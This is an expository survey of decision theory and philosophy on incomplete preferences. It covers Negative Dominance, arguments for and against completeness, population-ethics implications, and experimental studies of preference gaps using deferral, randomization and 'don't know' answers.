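Manzini and Mariotti had a different kind of gap in mind. They wanted to represent preferences by intervals of utility instead of single numbers. In the simplest such model, a chooser prefers one option to another exactly when its whole interval lies above the other's. No such intervals fit the four jobs. Suppose the interval for A+ lies above that for A, and the interval for B+ above that for B. If the top of A's interval is no higher than the top of B's, then the interval for B+ also lies above that for A. Otherwise the interval for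 A+ lies above that for B. Either way, she prefers one of two jobs that she was supposed to find incomparable.

In *How vague can one be?*, Manzini and Mariotti (2004) had already considered a similar axiom for people who can postpone a choice. Under this axiom, someone who can't decide between a and b, or between c and d, also can't decide between keeping a and c open and keeping b and d open. Manzini and Mariotti found it less compelling than the corresponding axiom for strict preferences.

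### Lederman's theory

Negative Dominance only rules out preferences, so Lederman combined it with two principles that require certain preferences. Under Good Expectations, if a chooser can rank every pair of outcomes in a gamble, the gamble is exactly as good to her as its average outcome. This assumes, as the example of Mira does, that the chooser values each good in proportion to its amount and is neutral about risk. Under Stochastic Dominance, she prefers a gamble to any other gamble that it dominates.

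The usual definition of dominance needs revising when some outcomes are incomparable. Lederman credits the problem to the philosopher Jeffrey Russell. Suppose one gamble gives slightly more than a 2/3 chance of (2, 2) and otherwise (0, 0), while another gives equal chances of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). For every outcome, the first gamble has at least as high a chance as the second of yielding something at least as good, so it dominates the second by the usual definition. But the first gamble can yield (0, 0), which is worse than every possible outcome of the second.

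The repaired definition divides the probability of both gambles into matching portions. The first gamble dominates the second if the portions can be paired so that the first gamble's outcome is at least as good in every pair and better in at least one. This is essentially Sauro's test of moving probability to better outcomes.

The woman prefers (4, 4) to (−2, −2), so under the theory the Easy Game is exactly as good to her as its average, (1, 1), and she prefers it to her present job. She can't rank A against B, so Good Expectations doesn't apply to the Hard Game. The theory doesn't rank the Hard Game against her present job or the Easy Game, whereas the unanimity rule makes her indifferent between the two games.

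Many gambles with incomparable outcomes can still be ranked. Take a 3/4 chance of C and a 1/4 chance of B. She can't rank C against B, so she can't simply use the average. But she can compare the gamble with a worse one:

| Step | Option | Score on u1 | Score on u2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3/4 chance of C (½, ½), 1/4 chance of B (−2, 4) | 2 or −2 | 2 or 10 |
| Replace B with a worse job | 3/4 chance of C (½, ½), 1/4 chance of (−1, 1) | 2 or −2 | 2 or 2 |
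| Take the average | (1/8, 5/8) for certain | 1 | 2 |
| Compare | Present job (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The starting gamble dominates the one in the second row. In that second gamble, C is better than the other job, so Good Expectations applies, and the average is better than her present job. By transitivity, she prefers the starting gamble to her present job. The same steps work for any chance of B below one half, so here the theory agrees with the unanimity rule. She can disregard most of B's advantage on u2 and the gamble is still better than her present job. She can't do this in the Hard Game, because each job's advantage is needed to make up for the other's shortfall.

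Lederman's consistency proof uses the smallest ranking that satisfies transitivity and the two principles. In this ranking, L is at least as good as M if L dominates M or if a chain like the one above connects them. In such a chain, L dominates a gamble G whose outcomes she can all rank, the average of G is at least as good as the average of another such gamble H, and H dominates M. (Either dominance step may be unnecessary.) The average of G is never better than G's best outcome, and the average of H is never worse than H's worst, so L must contain an outcome at least as good as some outcome of M. If no outcome of L were strictly better than any outcome of M, every step would be an equality, and she would be indifferent between L and M. So if she strictly prefers L to M, some outcome of L is better than some outcome of M, as Negative Dominance requires.

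The proof assumes that any gain in one good at the expense of another leaves the chooser with a gap. The woman does accept some trades, but the argument still applies to her if each job is described by its scores on u1 and u2, because she ranks one job at least as high as another exactly when neither of its scores is lower. No step in the chain lowers either average score. The smallest ranking therefore never reverses how the unanimity rule ranks a pair, and differs from that rule only by leaving more pairs unranked. One of those pairs includes the gamble with a 0.2% chance of C, which the bare principle did not rank.

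The ranking of gambles satisfies only a restricted form of independence, which Lederman calls Comparable Independence. Mixing two gambles with a third preserves their order if the chooser can rank every pair of outcomes that appear in the three gambles. The ranking also satisfies mixture continuity.

Outside that restriction, independence can fail even between options she finds equally good. An even chance of gaining or losing four units of pay is exactly as good to the woman as her present job, and so is an even chance of gaining or losing four units of free time. Yet if a coin toss decides which of these two gambles she faces, the theory doesn't rank the combination against her job. She is neutral about risk, so this violation of independence can't be defended in the usual way, by saying that people care about security. Lederman thinks a better theory might avoid this particular failure,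 but leaves open whether one exists. He also looked for a utility function, or a set of them, that would represent such preferences by a simple formula, and didn't find one.

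## The view that rational preferences leave no gaps

The last three views disagree only about people who have preference gaps. If the woman choosing between jobs has a single rate of exchange between pay and free time, expected utility determines whether the coin toss between A and B is better than her present job, and her preferences satisfy Negative Dominance. Defenders of completeness hold that a rational person's preferences never have gaps, so they need another explanation of why a small bonus so often fails to settle a hard choice.

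### Ignorance of one's own ranking

Perhaps the woman has a complete ranking but doesn't know what it is. Suppose a unit of pay is worth 1.2 units of free time to her, but she can tell only that the rate lies between 1/3 and 3. She knows that she prefers A+ to A, because A+ brings more of both goods. But A is better than B only if the rate is above 1, and A+ is better than B only if it is above 0.92, so the bonus barely helps her decide whether she prefers A+ to B. Similarly, someone who can't tell which of two large jars holds more coins still can't tell after adding a coin to one of them, though she knows that jar is fuller than before.

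Raz rejected this reading because he thought two careers could be incomparable even for someone who had overlooked nothing. Chang's example of coffee and jasmine tea is even harder to explain on this reading than the example of careers.

Ignorance also doesn't lead straight back to the standard advice. Suppose the woman thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1/2 or 2 and wants to choose the job that is worth more to her on average. The answer depends on the unit:

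| Rate | A, in free time | B, in free time | A, in pay | B, in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

She would need a common scale for the two possible rates, and her probabilities don't supply one.

### Vagueness about which ranking is hers

Her preferences might instead be vague. Perhaps she has no exact rate of exchange, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. On one common account, a vague word has a range of acceptable precise meanings, and a sentence is definitely true if it is true on all of them. Suppose every rate from 1/3 to 3 is an acceptable way to make her preferences precise. Then she definitely prefers A+ to A, but it is indefinite whether she prefers A to B, and still indefinite whether she prefers A+ to B. Yet at every rate she either prefers one of A and B to the other or is indifferent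 between them, so she definitely ranks them, though it is indefinite how.

On this reading, the premises of the small-improvement argument are never all true together. She prefers neither A nor B only if the rate is exactly 1, and at that rate she prefers A+ to B. Each claim sounds acceptable on its own because "she doesn't prefer A", "she doesn't prefer B" and "she doesn't prefer A+ to B" are each true at some of the rates. The mathematics is the same as for the unanimity rule, which uses a set of admissible utility functions. The two views differ over whether disagreement within the set is a gap in her preferences or a borderline case.

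Chang replied that we can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation without leaving anything important unresolved, whereas someone who stipulated which of two careers was better would still face the question she started with. A defender of the vagueness reading can reply that a career matters more than a hairline, so an arbitrary decision about it is bound to feel unsatisfactory.

John Broome argued in 1997 that vagueness rules out real gaps. Suppose the pay in job A gradually rises until A is better than B. If there is a gap, there should be a stretch near its edge where B is clearly not better than A, but it is vague whether A is better than B. Under Broome's "collapsing principle", if B is not better than A, and it is not definitely false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. So A is better throughout the stretch, and the edge is not vague. Gaps could therefore exist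 only if their edges were perfectly sharp, which is hard to believe.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, share Broome's conclusion but reject his principle because it fails for weight. Suppose a sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is not yet definite whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and the statue is not heavier than the original bronze plus the crown. Broome's principle would then imply that the statue is heavier than the original bronze but lighter than the original bronze plus the crown, as if only some of the crown belonged to it.

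### What a forced choice reveals

Economists often define preference by choice. On one definition, a person finds X at least as good as Y if she would be willing to take X when Y is the only alternative. Someone who must take one of two jobs does take one, so this definition makes her preferences complete whatever goes on in her mind. She might also resolve every hard choice in the same way, for example by acting as if a unit of pay were worth exactly one unit of free time. She would then choose just as someone with that complete ranking would, so a theory meant only to predict choices can ignore any gaps in her preferences.

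If she is less consistent, the definition makes her preferences complete but not transitive. Suppose she is willing to choose either option between A and B, and between A+ and B, but always chooses A+ over A. By the definition, she is indifferent between A+ and B, and between B and A, but prefers A+ to A. The small-improvement argument assumes transitivity, so someone certain of completeness could use the same case to conclude that rational preferences need not be transitive. But then no single utility function represents her preferences, and much of the reason for wanting completeness was to have such a function.

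Those who accept gaps reply that choosing is not the same as preferring. The woman may take A because a deadline forces her to take something, without wanting it any more than B. Acting on one fixed rate may be a sensible policy, but adopting a policy doesn't show that she had the ranking beforehand, or that reason required that rate instead of another. (Whether people without such a policy lose out over a series of choices is a separate matter.)

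### The argument from language

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl derive completeness from the logic of comparative words such as "better", "healthier" and "more". Their principle, Comparability, applies to any adjective F and any two things that are each at least as F as themselves. Of two such things, one must be at least as F as the other. The principle doesn't imply that the square root of two and the Eiffel Tower are comparable in height, because a number is not as tall as itself. The comparative word must also keep a single meaning, which "long" does not when it describes both the duration of a seminar and the length of Fifth Avenue.

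Their main evidence is that certain inferences seem valid whatever the adjective:

- Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's is better.
- Taylor's paper is no better than Kyle's, so Kyle's is at least as good.
- Taylor's paper is no less interesting than Kyle's, so it is at least as interesting.

If the papers could be incomparable, each premise could be true while its conclusion was false. The pattern also holds for verbs. If Sue doesn't admire Gandhi as much as she admires Martin Luther King, she admires King more. The same reasoning would apply to preference, since someone who doesn't want one job as much as another would want the other job more.

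Dorr and colleagues consider several ways to explain these inferences without Comparability. One is that listeners read more into "not" than it literally means, as when "Cassidy is not happy" suggests that Cassidy is unhappy. But a speaker can add "and not unhappy either", whereas it sounds contradictory to say that Cassidy is no less happy than Riley but not at least as happy. Another is that every comparison presupposes that the two things are comparable. If so, "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she'll only get an A−" should sound presumptuous when one paper is better written and the other more accurate, but it doesn't.

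Some comparisons appear to be exceptions. A work of philosophy may be more edifying but less entertaining than a fantasy novel, so neither is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. Dorr and colleagues treat "edifying and entertaining" as two comparisons combined in one phrase, and point out that such phrases also break rules of comparison that nobody in the debate wants to give up.

A defender of gaps can say that the inferences feel valid only because most pairs are comparable. Dorr and colleagues answer that many generalizations hold in most cases without feeling logically valid. They also argue that the case for the transitivity of "better", which the small-improvement argument needs, rests on similar intuitions. This challenges philosophers who trust one intuition about "better" and dismiss the other.

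Some of their other arguments start from Strong Monotonicity, the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't. It rules out a chain of things, each incomparable with the next, that begins with something good and ends with something that isn't, because at some point a good thing would be followed by one that isn't good, and so would be better than it. Carlson and Risberg (2024) replied to these arguments in *In defense of value incomparability*. One reason for caution is that Strong Monotonicity follows from Comparability together with a much weaker principle, that anything at least as good as a good thing is good. Someone who rejects Comparability can keep the weaker principle and drop Strong Monotonicity.

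The argument from language doesn't stop decision theorists from defining a relation that has gaps, as Dorr and colleagues in effect concede. Logicians sometimes define "at least as strong as" to mean "entails", which leaves many pairs of propositions unranked. Dorr and colleagues don't count this as a counterexample, because the meaning is stipulated. A decision theorist can likewise stipulate that L ≽ M means that L does at least as well as M at every rate the woman hasn't ruled out, and that relation has gaps whatever the logic of "better" turns out to be. The argument may still show that we shouldn't describe her as wanting neither job at least as much as the other. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl assume Comparability and work out what follows for preference, credence and choice.

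### Two people, two lives and a coin

*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, by Tarsney, Lederman and Dean Spears (2025), uses Negative Dominance to argue against the gaps that the principle was meant to accommodate. The argument is about value, both how good a life is for the person who lives it and how good an outcome is overall, so it bears on preferences only if a rational person's preferences should follow what is better.

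Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable in how good they are for the person living them. Artist+ is a slightly better artist's life, perhaps with a little more income. A fair coin decides which lives Ana and Ben will lead:

| Gamble | Person | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Ana | Artist | Banker |
| Mixed | Ben | Banker | Artist |
| Matched | Ana | Artist+ | Banker |
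| Matched | Ben | Artist | Banker |

Ben has the same prospects in both gambles, an even chance of each life. Ana's prospects are better in the matched gamble, because Artist+ replaces Artist. Under a principle called Personal Good, a gamble is better overall if it gives some people stochastically dominant prospects and everyone else equally good ones. So the matched gamble is better.

An outcome with two bankers differs from one with an artist and a banker in only one person's life. The two lives that person might have are incomparable, so the outcomes seem incomparable too. The same is true of an outcome with two artists, even with the improvement in Artist+, if that improvement is small enough. So no outcome of the matched gamble is better than any outcome of the mixed one, and by Negative Dominance the matched gamble is not better. The two principles therefore contradict each other, but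 the contradiction disappears if the lives are comparable.

The argument has three further assumptions. Richness is the assumption that these outcomes and gambles are among those to be ranked. Under Incomparability Transmission, if two outcomes differ only in one person's life, and the two versions of that life are incomparable, then the outcomes are incomparable too. Under Small Improvements, some slight improvement or worsening of one person's life leaves an outcome incomparable with both of the others. The argument needs only one case with this structure, so rejecting the assumptions in their general form is not enough to avoid its conclusion.

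It is tempting to object that Artist+ for Ana and Artist for Ben is better than Artist for Ana and Banker for Ben, since it is better for Ana and not worse for Ben. But if being better for someone and worse for nobody were enough, outcomes could be better than each other in a circle. Here a minus sign marks a slightly worse version of a life:

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Would be better than the next because |
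|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Artist | Banker− | Ana's life is better |
| 2 | Artist− | Artist | Ben's life is better |
| 3 | Banker | Artist− | Ana's life is better |
| 4 | Banker− | Banker | Ben's life is better than in outcome 1 |

At each step, the other person's two lives are incomparable. This is the interpersonal version of the circle that led Doody to reject Strong Competitiveness.

Someone who values equality might object instead that two bankers are better than a banker and an artist. We can then move the improvement from the matched gamble to the mixed one. Personal Good now implies that the mixed gamble is better, although none of its outcomes is better.

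### How far the argument reaches

If nonexistence replaces the banker's life, the mixed gamble creates either Ana or Ben, and the matched gamble creates both or neither. This version matters in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Some philosophers hold that adding a person whose life is only slightly good makes an outcome neither better nor worse nor equally good. This view, called critical-range utilitarianism, avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that some enormous population of people with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population with excellent lives. It also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, the claim that adding a few people with bad lives can be better than adding many with good ones. But it is inconsistent with holding both Personal Good and Negative Dominance.

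Whole groups can replace Ana and Ben. Perhaps modestly good lives for everyone in a group are incomparable with excellent lives for half and mediocre lives for the rest. If swapping one pattern for the other makes outcomes incomparable no matter how other people fare, the same table results in the same contradiction. This version applies even if all individual lives are comparable.

Tarsney and his co-authors also argue from a complete ranking of outcomes to a complete ranking of gambles. They start with a coin toss between two populations and replace each population with an equally good one, so that nobody could exist on both heads and tails. They then move the people who would have existed on tails into the heads outcome, leaving tails empty. Each person has the same chance of the same life as before, so by Personal Good the new gamble is exactly as good. Once two gambles have been changed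 in this way, comparing them only requires comparing their outcomes on heads. The method works for gambles with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities. It also assumes transitivity, stochastic dominance, and that any large enough set of people could make up an equally good outcome.

### Keeping the gaps

One way to keep the view that some lives are incomparable is to reject Personal Good. Egalitarians already have a reason to do so. Suppose one coin toss decides which of two people gets slightly more than 1 unit of welfare while the other gets none, and another toss gives both people 1 unit or both none. Personal Good ranks the first toss higher. That reason doesn't help much with the original artist and banker case, where the gamble that Personal Good ranks higher also gives Ana and Ben the same kind of life. A better reason may be that nobody benefits from how her life might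 have gone, so it is unclear that a gamble can be good for a person.

The two principles also conflict when all outcomes are comparable. Imagine a process that creates one person, then two, then four, doubling each time, with a one in three chance of stopping after each group. When it stops, everyone in the last group has a life of welfare −1 and everyone in earlier groups has +1. Anyone who exists has a two in three chance of a good life, but total welfare is always −1. Reversing the signs gives everyone worse prospects, but total welfare is always +1. Personal Good favours the first process. If total welfare measures how good an outcome is, Negative Dominance forbids this. So at least one principle needs restricting when populations have no upper limit, which makes it less surprising that at least one fails for Ana and Ben too.

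Infinite populations give a more direct reason to accept gaps. Under fairly weak assumptions, no complete ranking of them has a finite description, so nobody could state one. It also seems odd to use principles for gambles to discover how an artist's life compares with a banker's, because we would expect the comparison of lives to come first.

The other way out is to reject Negative Dominance. Tarsney and his co-authors suggest replacing it with the weaker principle that one gamble is better than another only if, on every complete ranking compatible with the gaps, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. If the artist's life is at least as good as the banker's, then Artist+ for Ana and Artist for Ben is better than either outcome of the mixed gamble. If the banker's life is better, then the outcome with two bankers is better than either. The matched gamble therefore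 passes the test in both cases. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the weaker principle is consistent with their other assumptions when everything is finite.

Anyone who accepts the unanimity rule can give this reply. The woman's toss between A and B passes the same test against her present job, since at every rate at least one of the two jobs is better than staying. People who think apparent gaps are vagueness can also give it, because on their view it can be definite that a gamble contains a better outcome but indefinite which outcome that is. Schoenfield, Doody, and Bales and colleagues can't, because their principles for comparing gambles state by state commit them to Negative Dominance. They would have to reject Personal Good to keep the view that some lives are incomparable.

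## Whether people's preferences have gaps: the experiments

Economists usually find out what people prefer by making them choose, but a single forced choice can't reveal a gap. Experimenters therefore let people avoid choosing, for example by postponing the decision, leaving it to chance or answering "I don't know". Indifferent people might do this too, so many experiments add a small payment, or improve one option step by step, which works like the sweetening test.

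Most of the experiments use gambles for money. Nobody has trouble ranking $8 and $9, so any gap in preferences that these experiments find is between gambles, not between outcomes. Like Aumann's cocoa drinker, a participant may rank every outcome and still be unsure how much risk to accept, or she may be unsure of the probabilities. Few experiments have used outcomes that differ in kind, as the woman's job offers do.

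### Paying to wait

Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, assumed that a person is unable to rank two options if and only if she strictly prefers postponing the choice to committing to either. To test for such cases, he and Anthony Ziegelmeyer recruited people for two sessions. Participants compared a sure sum with a lottery that gave equal chances of two sums, and could either commit immediately or wait. Those who committed immediately received a small bonus. An indifferent person loses nothing by committing, so she should commit and take the bonus.

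*Are preferences incomplete?*, an early version of the study, reports that two-thirds of the participants whose choices fitted the underlying theory showed some incompleteness. Average incompleteness was about 17% on a measure that is zero for a complete ranking. Riskier lotteries were not noticeably harder to compare with sure sums. *Are preferences complete?* (Danan and Ziegelmeyer, 2006) again found significant incompleteness when waiting had a small cost.

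The payment rules out indifference, but people with complete preferences can also have reasons to wait. They may expect to learn something, like Bob with his trial piano lessons, or want to put off the effort of thinking. The method can miss gaps too, because someone who expects to be just as undecided next week has no reason to pay for the delay.

*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), a study of decisions about disclosing personal data, shows how hard such results are to interpret. At baseline, 22% of participants chose to decide later. The share rose to 61% when deciding early was made worse, and fell to 14% when waiting was made worse. The study presents the difference between these effects as evidence that people like to keep their options open. But the share could fall by at most 22 points, and the fall was small enough to be due to chance. Also, people who can rank their options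 may still want to keep them open.

### Leaving the choice to chance

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (2015), Cettolin and Riedl asked students in Maastricht to choose between two urns 21 times. Drawing the winning colour from either urn paid €15. The first urn had a known number of winning balls, which went down from 100 to none in steps of five. The second always held 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Participants could pick an urn or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the choice to a fair chance device.

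Someone who is truly indifferent when the first urn has 40 winning balls must prefer it when it has 45, so she should tick the box at most once. Of the 35 participants in the main analysis, 48% ticked it at least twice, usually in consecutive rows. This analysis left out 20 people who made plainly bad choices, such as turning down a certain win, but including them gave much the same result.

We would expect this pattern from people who have a range of probabilities for the unknown urn. If a student thinks its chance of winning could be anything from 33% to 47%, she can't rank it against a known urn with 35, 40 or 45 winning balls. Raising the unknown urn's prize to €20 should move her undecided range towards known urns with more winning balls. Cettolin and Riedl found this shift in a separate group.

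They also tested for error. If people ticked the box out of carelessness, or because they didn't notice small differences, they should also have done so when a sure €7.50 replaced the unknown urn. But in that version 90% ticked it at most once. Distorted perceptions of probability couldn't explain much either, because only 3 of the 17 people who ticked the box repeatedly were insensitive enough to changes in probability.

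Hedging was harder to exclude, because someone who ranks all the options but dislikes unknown odds may prefer a coin toss between the urns, which makes her less dependent on the unknown one. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added an experiment to separate the two explanations. As Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) describe it in *Difficult Decisions*, the test measured what people would pay for the toss. Someone with complete preferences who wants the toss for its own sake should pay something for it, while someone who can't decide need not. Among those who had repeatedly left the choice to chance, about half behaved as if their preferences had gaps and a third as if they liked randomizing. The rest fitted both descriptions. If the same shares hold in the first experiment, about a quarter of its participants had gaps and showed no sign of liking to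 randomize.

Agranov and Ortoleva (2023), in *Ranges of Randomization*, found much more randomizing, even though all the probabilities were known. They analysed the choices of 148 undergraduates in California. In one question, students compared an even chance of $20 or nothing with a sure sum that rose from row to row. In each row they could choose either option or set the odds of getting one or the other. Under expected utility, a mixture is never better than the better of its two parts, so nobody should randomize in more than one row. But 72% randomized in several rows, on average for every sum from $5.30 to $11.90. Only 21% did not randomize in more than one row in any of the three questions of this kind.

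Error is unlikely to explain ranges this wide. For 85% of those who randomized over several rows in this question, the odds also moved in one direction as the sure sum rose. Agranov and Ortoleva doubt that the students were trying to please the experimenters, since a much smaller range would have been enough. They leave open whether the students had gaps in their preferences or had complete preferences that violate independence and favour mixtures. Some students may also have randomized to avoid blaming themselves for a bad result.

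The unanimity rule does not show which of these readings is correct. If a student can't rank $8 against the lottery, two-way independence implies that she can't rank a mixture of the two against either of them. She may still choose the mixture, but not because she prefers it. So treating randomizing as a sign of a gap requires a further assumption about how people choose when they can't rank their options.

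The results also depend heavily on how the experimenters ask. Both teams had participants choose between sure sums and lotteries with known odds, yet 72% randomized in more than one row in California and only 10% did in Maastricht. Agranov and Ortoleva suggest two possible reasons for the low rate: the Maastricht students had to call themselves "indifferent", and the only mixture they could choose was 50-50.

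### Saying "I don't know"

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people say directly that they couldn't rank two gambles. They recruited 639 Americans online and gave them gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. In each of 50 comparisons, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same or say they didn't know. An algorithm would learn from their rankings, ignoring every "don't know", and later choose a gamble for them, so participants had a reason to leave out rankings they didn't trust.

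Thirty-nine percent of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but such answers made up only about 3% of all comparisons. Participants also distinguished not knowing from indifference. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. In other comparisons, "the same" was more common for similar gambles and "don't know" for very different ones. Laziness doesn't seem to explain the "don't know" answers, since they took 10.5 seconds on average, compared with 8.8 for a strict preference, although that difference may be due to chance.

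Halevy and colleagues object that the payment scheme does not guarantee that honest answers are best. They also note that participants who prefer to randomize cannot convey this to the algorithm. Some of these participants may have answered "don't know" for that reason.

Nielsen and Rigotti also had the same people make all the comparisons without the last two answers. In 14% of the cases where participants had stated a strict preference, they now chose the other gamble. Counting these reversals as hidden gaps raises the share of people with incomplete preferences to 98%. That figure is weak evidence of gaps, because errors alone could produce a similar one. Each person had stated about 45 strict preferences, so an error in one answer out of fifteen would lead about 95% of people to contradict themselves at least once. Errors were clearly common, since when one gamble paid more whatever happened,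 participants failed to rank it higher 11% of the time.

Nielsen and Rigotti have a better argument for hidden gaps. The comparisons with more reversals also tended to be the ones where more people said they didn't know, with correlations of about 0.8. But people also make more mistakes when two gambles are close in value, so the reversals could still be errors.

### Whether information closes the gaps

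Nielsen and Rigotti tested whether people can't rank gambles because they don't know the probabilities. They repeated their experiment with about 300 new participants, who were told that the chance of the event was one third or one half. The share who were unsure of the probability fell from 47% to 11%, but the share who gave at least one "don't know" fell only from 39% to 37%. Among people who put the chance near one half, "don't know" answers fell from 3% of comparisons to 2%. They did not fall among people who put it near one third. Most of these gaps therefore seem to come from unsettled attitudes to risk.

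Withholding the payoffs had a much larger effect. Another 200 people compared gambles in which x and y stood for different unknown sums between $0 and $20:

| Payoffs if not a verb / if a verb | Strict preference | The same | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 / x against $14 / x | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| $14 / x against $8 / x | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| $14 / x against $14 / y | 13% | 51% | 36% |
| Complicated formulas, first pair | 46% | 6% | 48% |
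| Complicated formulas, second pair | 39% | 11% | 51% |

The first two rows show that people say "don't know" when the missing sums matter to the comparison, not whenever information is missing. In the third row, participants know nothing that favours x over y, so the standard theory predicts indifference. About half report it, but more than a third answer like Sauro's diner faced with two unfamiliar dishes. The last two rows are weaker evidence, because some participants may not have wanted to work through the formulas.

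Unknown probabilities played a larger role in the urn experiments, where replacing the unknown urn with a sure sum reduced the share of people who repeatedly left the choice to chance from 48% to 10%. This may be because participants knew less beforehand. Nielsen and Rigotti showed their participants a month of past words, ten of which were verbs, whereas the students in Maastricht knew nothing about the mix of colours in the second urn.

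### Gaps that come from beliefs alone

Halevy and colleagues designed an experiment in which answers could not depend on taste. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students in Toronto saw two shapes and could win 30 Canadian dollars by betting on the larger one. Everyone prefers winning to losing, so the only difficulty was judging the areas. For each shape, students stated what chance of winning would make a lottery for the same prize as good as betting on that shape. They could also state a range, and if a lottery's chance of winning fell within it, a fair coin toss would decide whether they got the bet or the lottery. They then chose between the two bets or set the odds of getting each.

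The main advance is a test that can rule out hedging. Suppose a student states a range of 45% to 55% for both shapes. Then at 55% she accepts a toss between the left bet and the lottery, and also a toss between the right bet and the lottery. If her preferences are complete, she must find each toss at least as good as the lottery alone. If she also likes to hedge, she should find an even mixture of the two tosses at least as good as the lottery too.

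That mixture gives her the lottery half the time and one of the two bets, picked at random, the other half. Since one of the shapes must be larger, a randomly picked bet wins 50% of the time. The whole mixture therefore wins 52.5% of the time, and she would be treating it as at least as good as a 55% chance of the same prize. A student whose preferences have a gap avoids the contradiction, because accepting a toss shows only that she didn't prefer the lottery to it.

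Students stated at least one range in 41% of rounds. In 43% of those rounds, or about a sixth of the total, their answers were inconsistent with complete preferences, even very general ones that allow hedging. Students tended to spend longer on rounds with ranges, and the results were similar for those who passed three easy checks. Of these experiments, this one gives the strongest evidence of gaps, but that evidence depends on the assumption that students treat each question separately.

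When the upper limits for the two shapes differ, the argument also needs a weak form of transitivity. This assumption may matter because *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports violations of both completeness and transitivity in the same set of choices. Most theories drop only one of these axioms, and if an experiment assumes one to test the other, researchers may reject the wrong one.

### Outcomes that differ in kind

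Experiments with real goods come closer to the choice between jobs. *Choice, Deferral and Consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2014) used 26 menus drawn from five products. Some participants had to choose from every menu, while others could defer at a small cost. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, the products were headsets, and 35% of those who could defer did so. Their choices were more consistent than those of participants who had to choose every time.

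The cost of deferring makes indifference an unlikely explanation. But deferring also let people examine the headsets, so someone with complete preferences might have paid for the information. Halevy and colleagues add that some participants seem to have worked out their preferences during the experiment.

Moral choices can involve much harder trade-offs. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) quotes an interview about who should receive a kidney. One patient would live ten more years and has a dependent, and the other would live twenty more years and has none. The interviewee thought about what ten years would mean to a child and said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." That suggests a gap in the person's preferences, but people can also lose sleep over a decision they are sure is right. A better test would be to ask whether one more year of life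 for the second patient would settle the choice.

### How people choose, and what reason requires

Many people seem to become cautious when they have to choose. Agranov and Ortoleva also asked their students the same questions without letting them randomize. The sum at which students switched from the lottery to the sure thing usually fell within the range where they had randomized. It tended to lie near the cautious end of the narrower range where they had set nearly even odds, or beyond that end. One explanation is that people who are unsure take the safer option.

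Forced choices are also less consistent. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, 4% of forced choices violated transitivity, compared with 1.7% of the strict preferences people stated when they could also answer "the same" or "don't know". Gaps probably explain only part of this difference. Of the violations, 29% involved a comparison that the participant had elsewhere left unranked or called a tie, but so did 22% of the consistent choices.

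None of these results shows whether a rational person's preferences can have gaps. Nielsen and Rigotti let subjects answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2", but someone with a complete ranking should say this if she hasn't worked it out, and someone with a vague ranking might say it too. The same two explanations could account for subjects who randomize over a wide range or are willing to pay to delay a choice.

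Even clear evidence of gaps would leave the question open, because people also make choices that nobody would defend, such as taking a gamble that pays less than another whatever happens. It matters more whether people stand by their gaps on reflection, as Aumann thought they do. Some support comes from a study cited by Agranov and Ortoleva, in which most randomizing persisted after explicit training. But people with complete preferences who like mixtures might also keep randomizing. A more direct test would be to show people the pairs they left unranked, explain the arguments for and against completeness, and ask whether they now want to rank them.

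## Which principle for gambles should give way

If rational preferences can have gaps, some attractive principles for ranking gambles must be false, because they contradict one another in two separate cases. In the first, the woman chooses between the plain gamble, which gives job A or B, and the sweetened gamble, which gives B+ or A+. Stochastic dominance requires her to prefer the sweetened gamble, but statewise maximality allows her not to. In the second, she compares her present job with a coin toss between A and B. Independence leads to a preference for the toss, which Negative Dominance rules out.

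### Swapping the sides of the coin

Hare argued for the sweetened gamble by relabelling the sides of the coin. His argument, as Lederman restates it, brings in a third gamble:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B |
| Swapped | A+ | B+ |
| Sweetened | B+ | A+ |

The swapped gamble gives the woman a better job than the plain gamble however the coin lands, so she must prefer it. The swapped and sweetened gambles differ only in which side of the coin brings which job. The coin is fair and she doesn't care about the sides themselves, so she should be indifferent between them. By transitivity, she prefers the sweetened gamble to the plain one.

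Doody presents this as a conflict among four principles. Neutrality requires an agent to be indifferent between gambles that give the same outcomes with the same chances. Strict Dominance requires her to prefer a gamble that is better in every state. The third principle is a form of transitivity that links preference with indifference, and the fourth, the Never Worse Principle, is his version of statewise maximality. Nobody who allows preference gaps can accept all four. Doody doesn't find this very troubling, because the best reason for accepting Neutrality is also a reason to reject the Never Worse Principle, and vice versa. Someone who thinks that states matter only through outcomes and their chances has no use for a principle that compares gambles state by state, while someone who cares about how the two gambles will actually compare has no reason to accept Neutrality.

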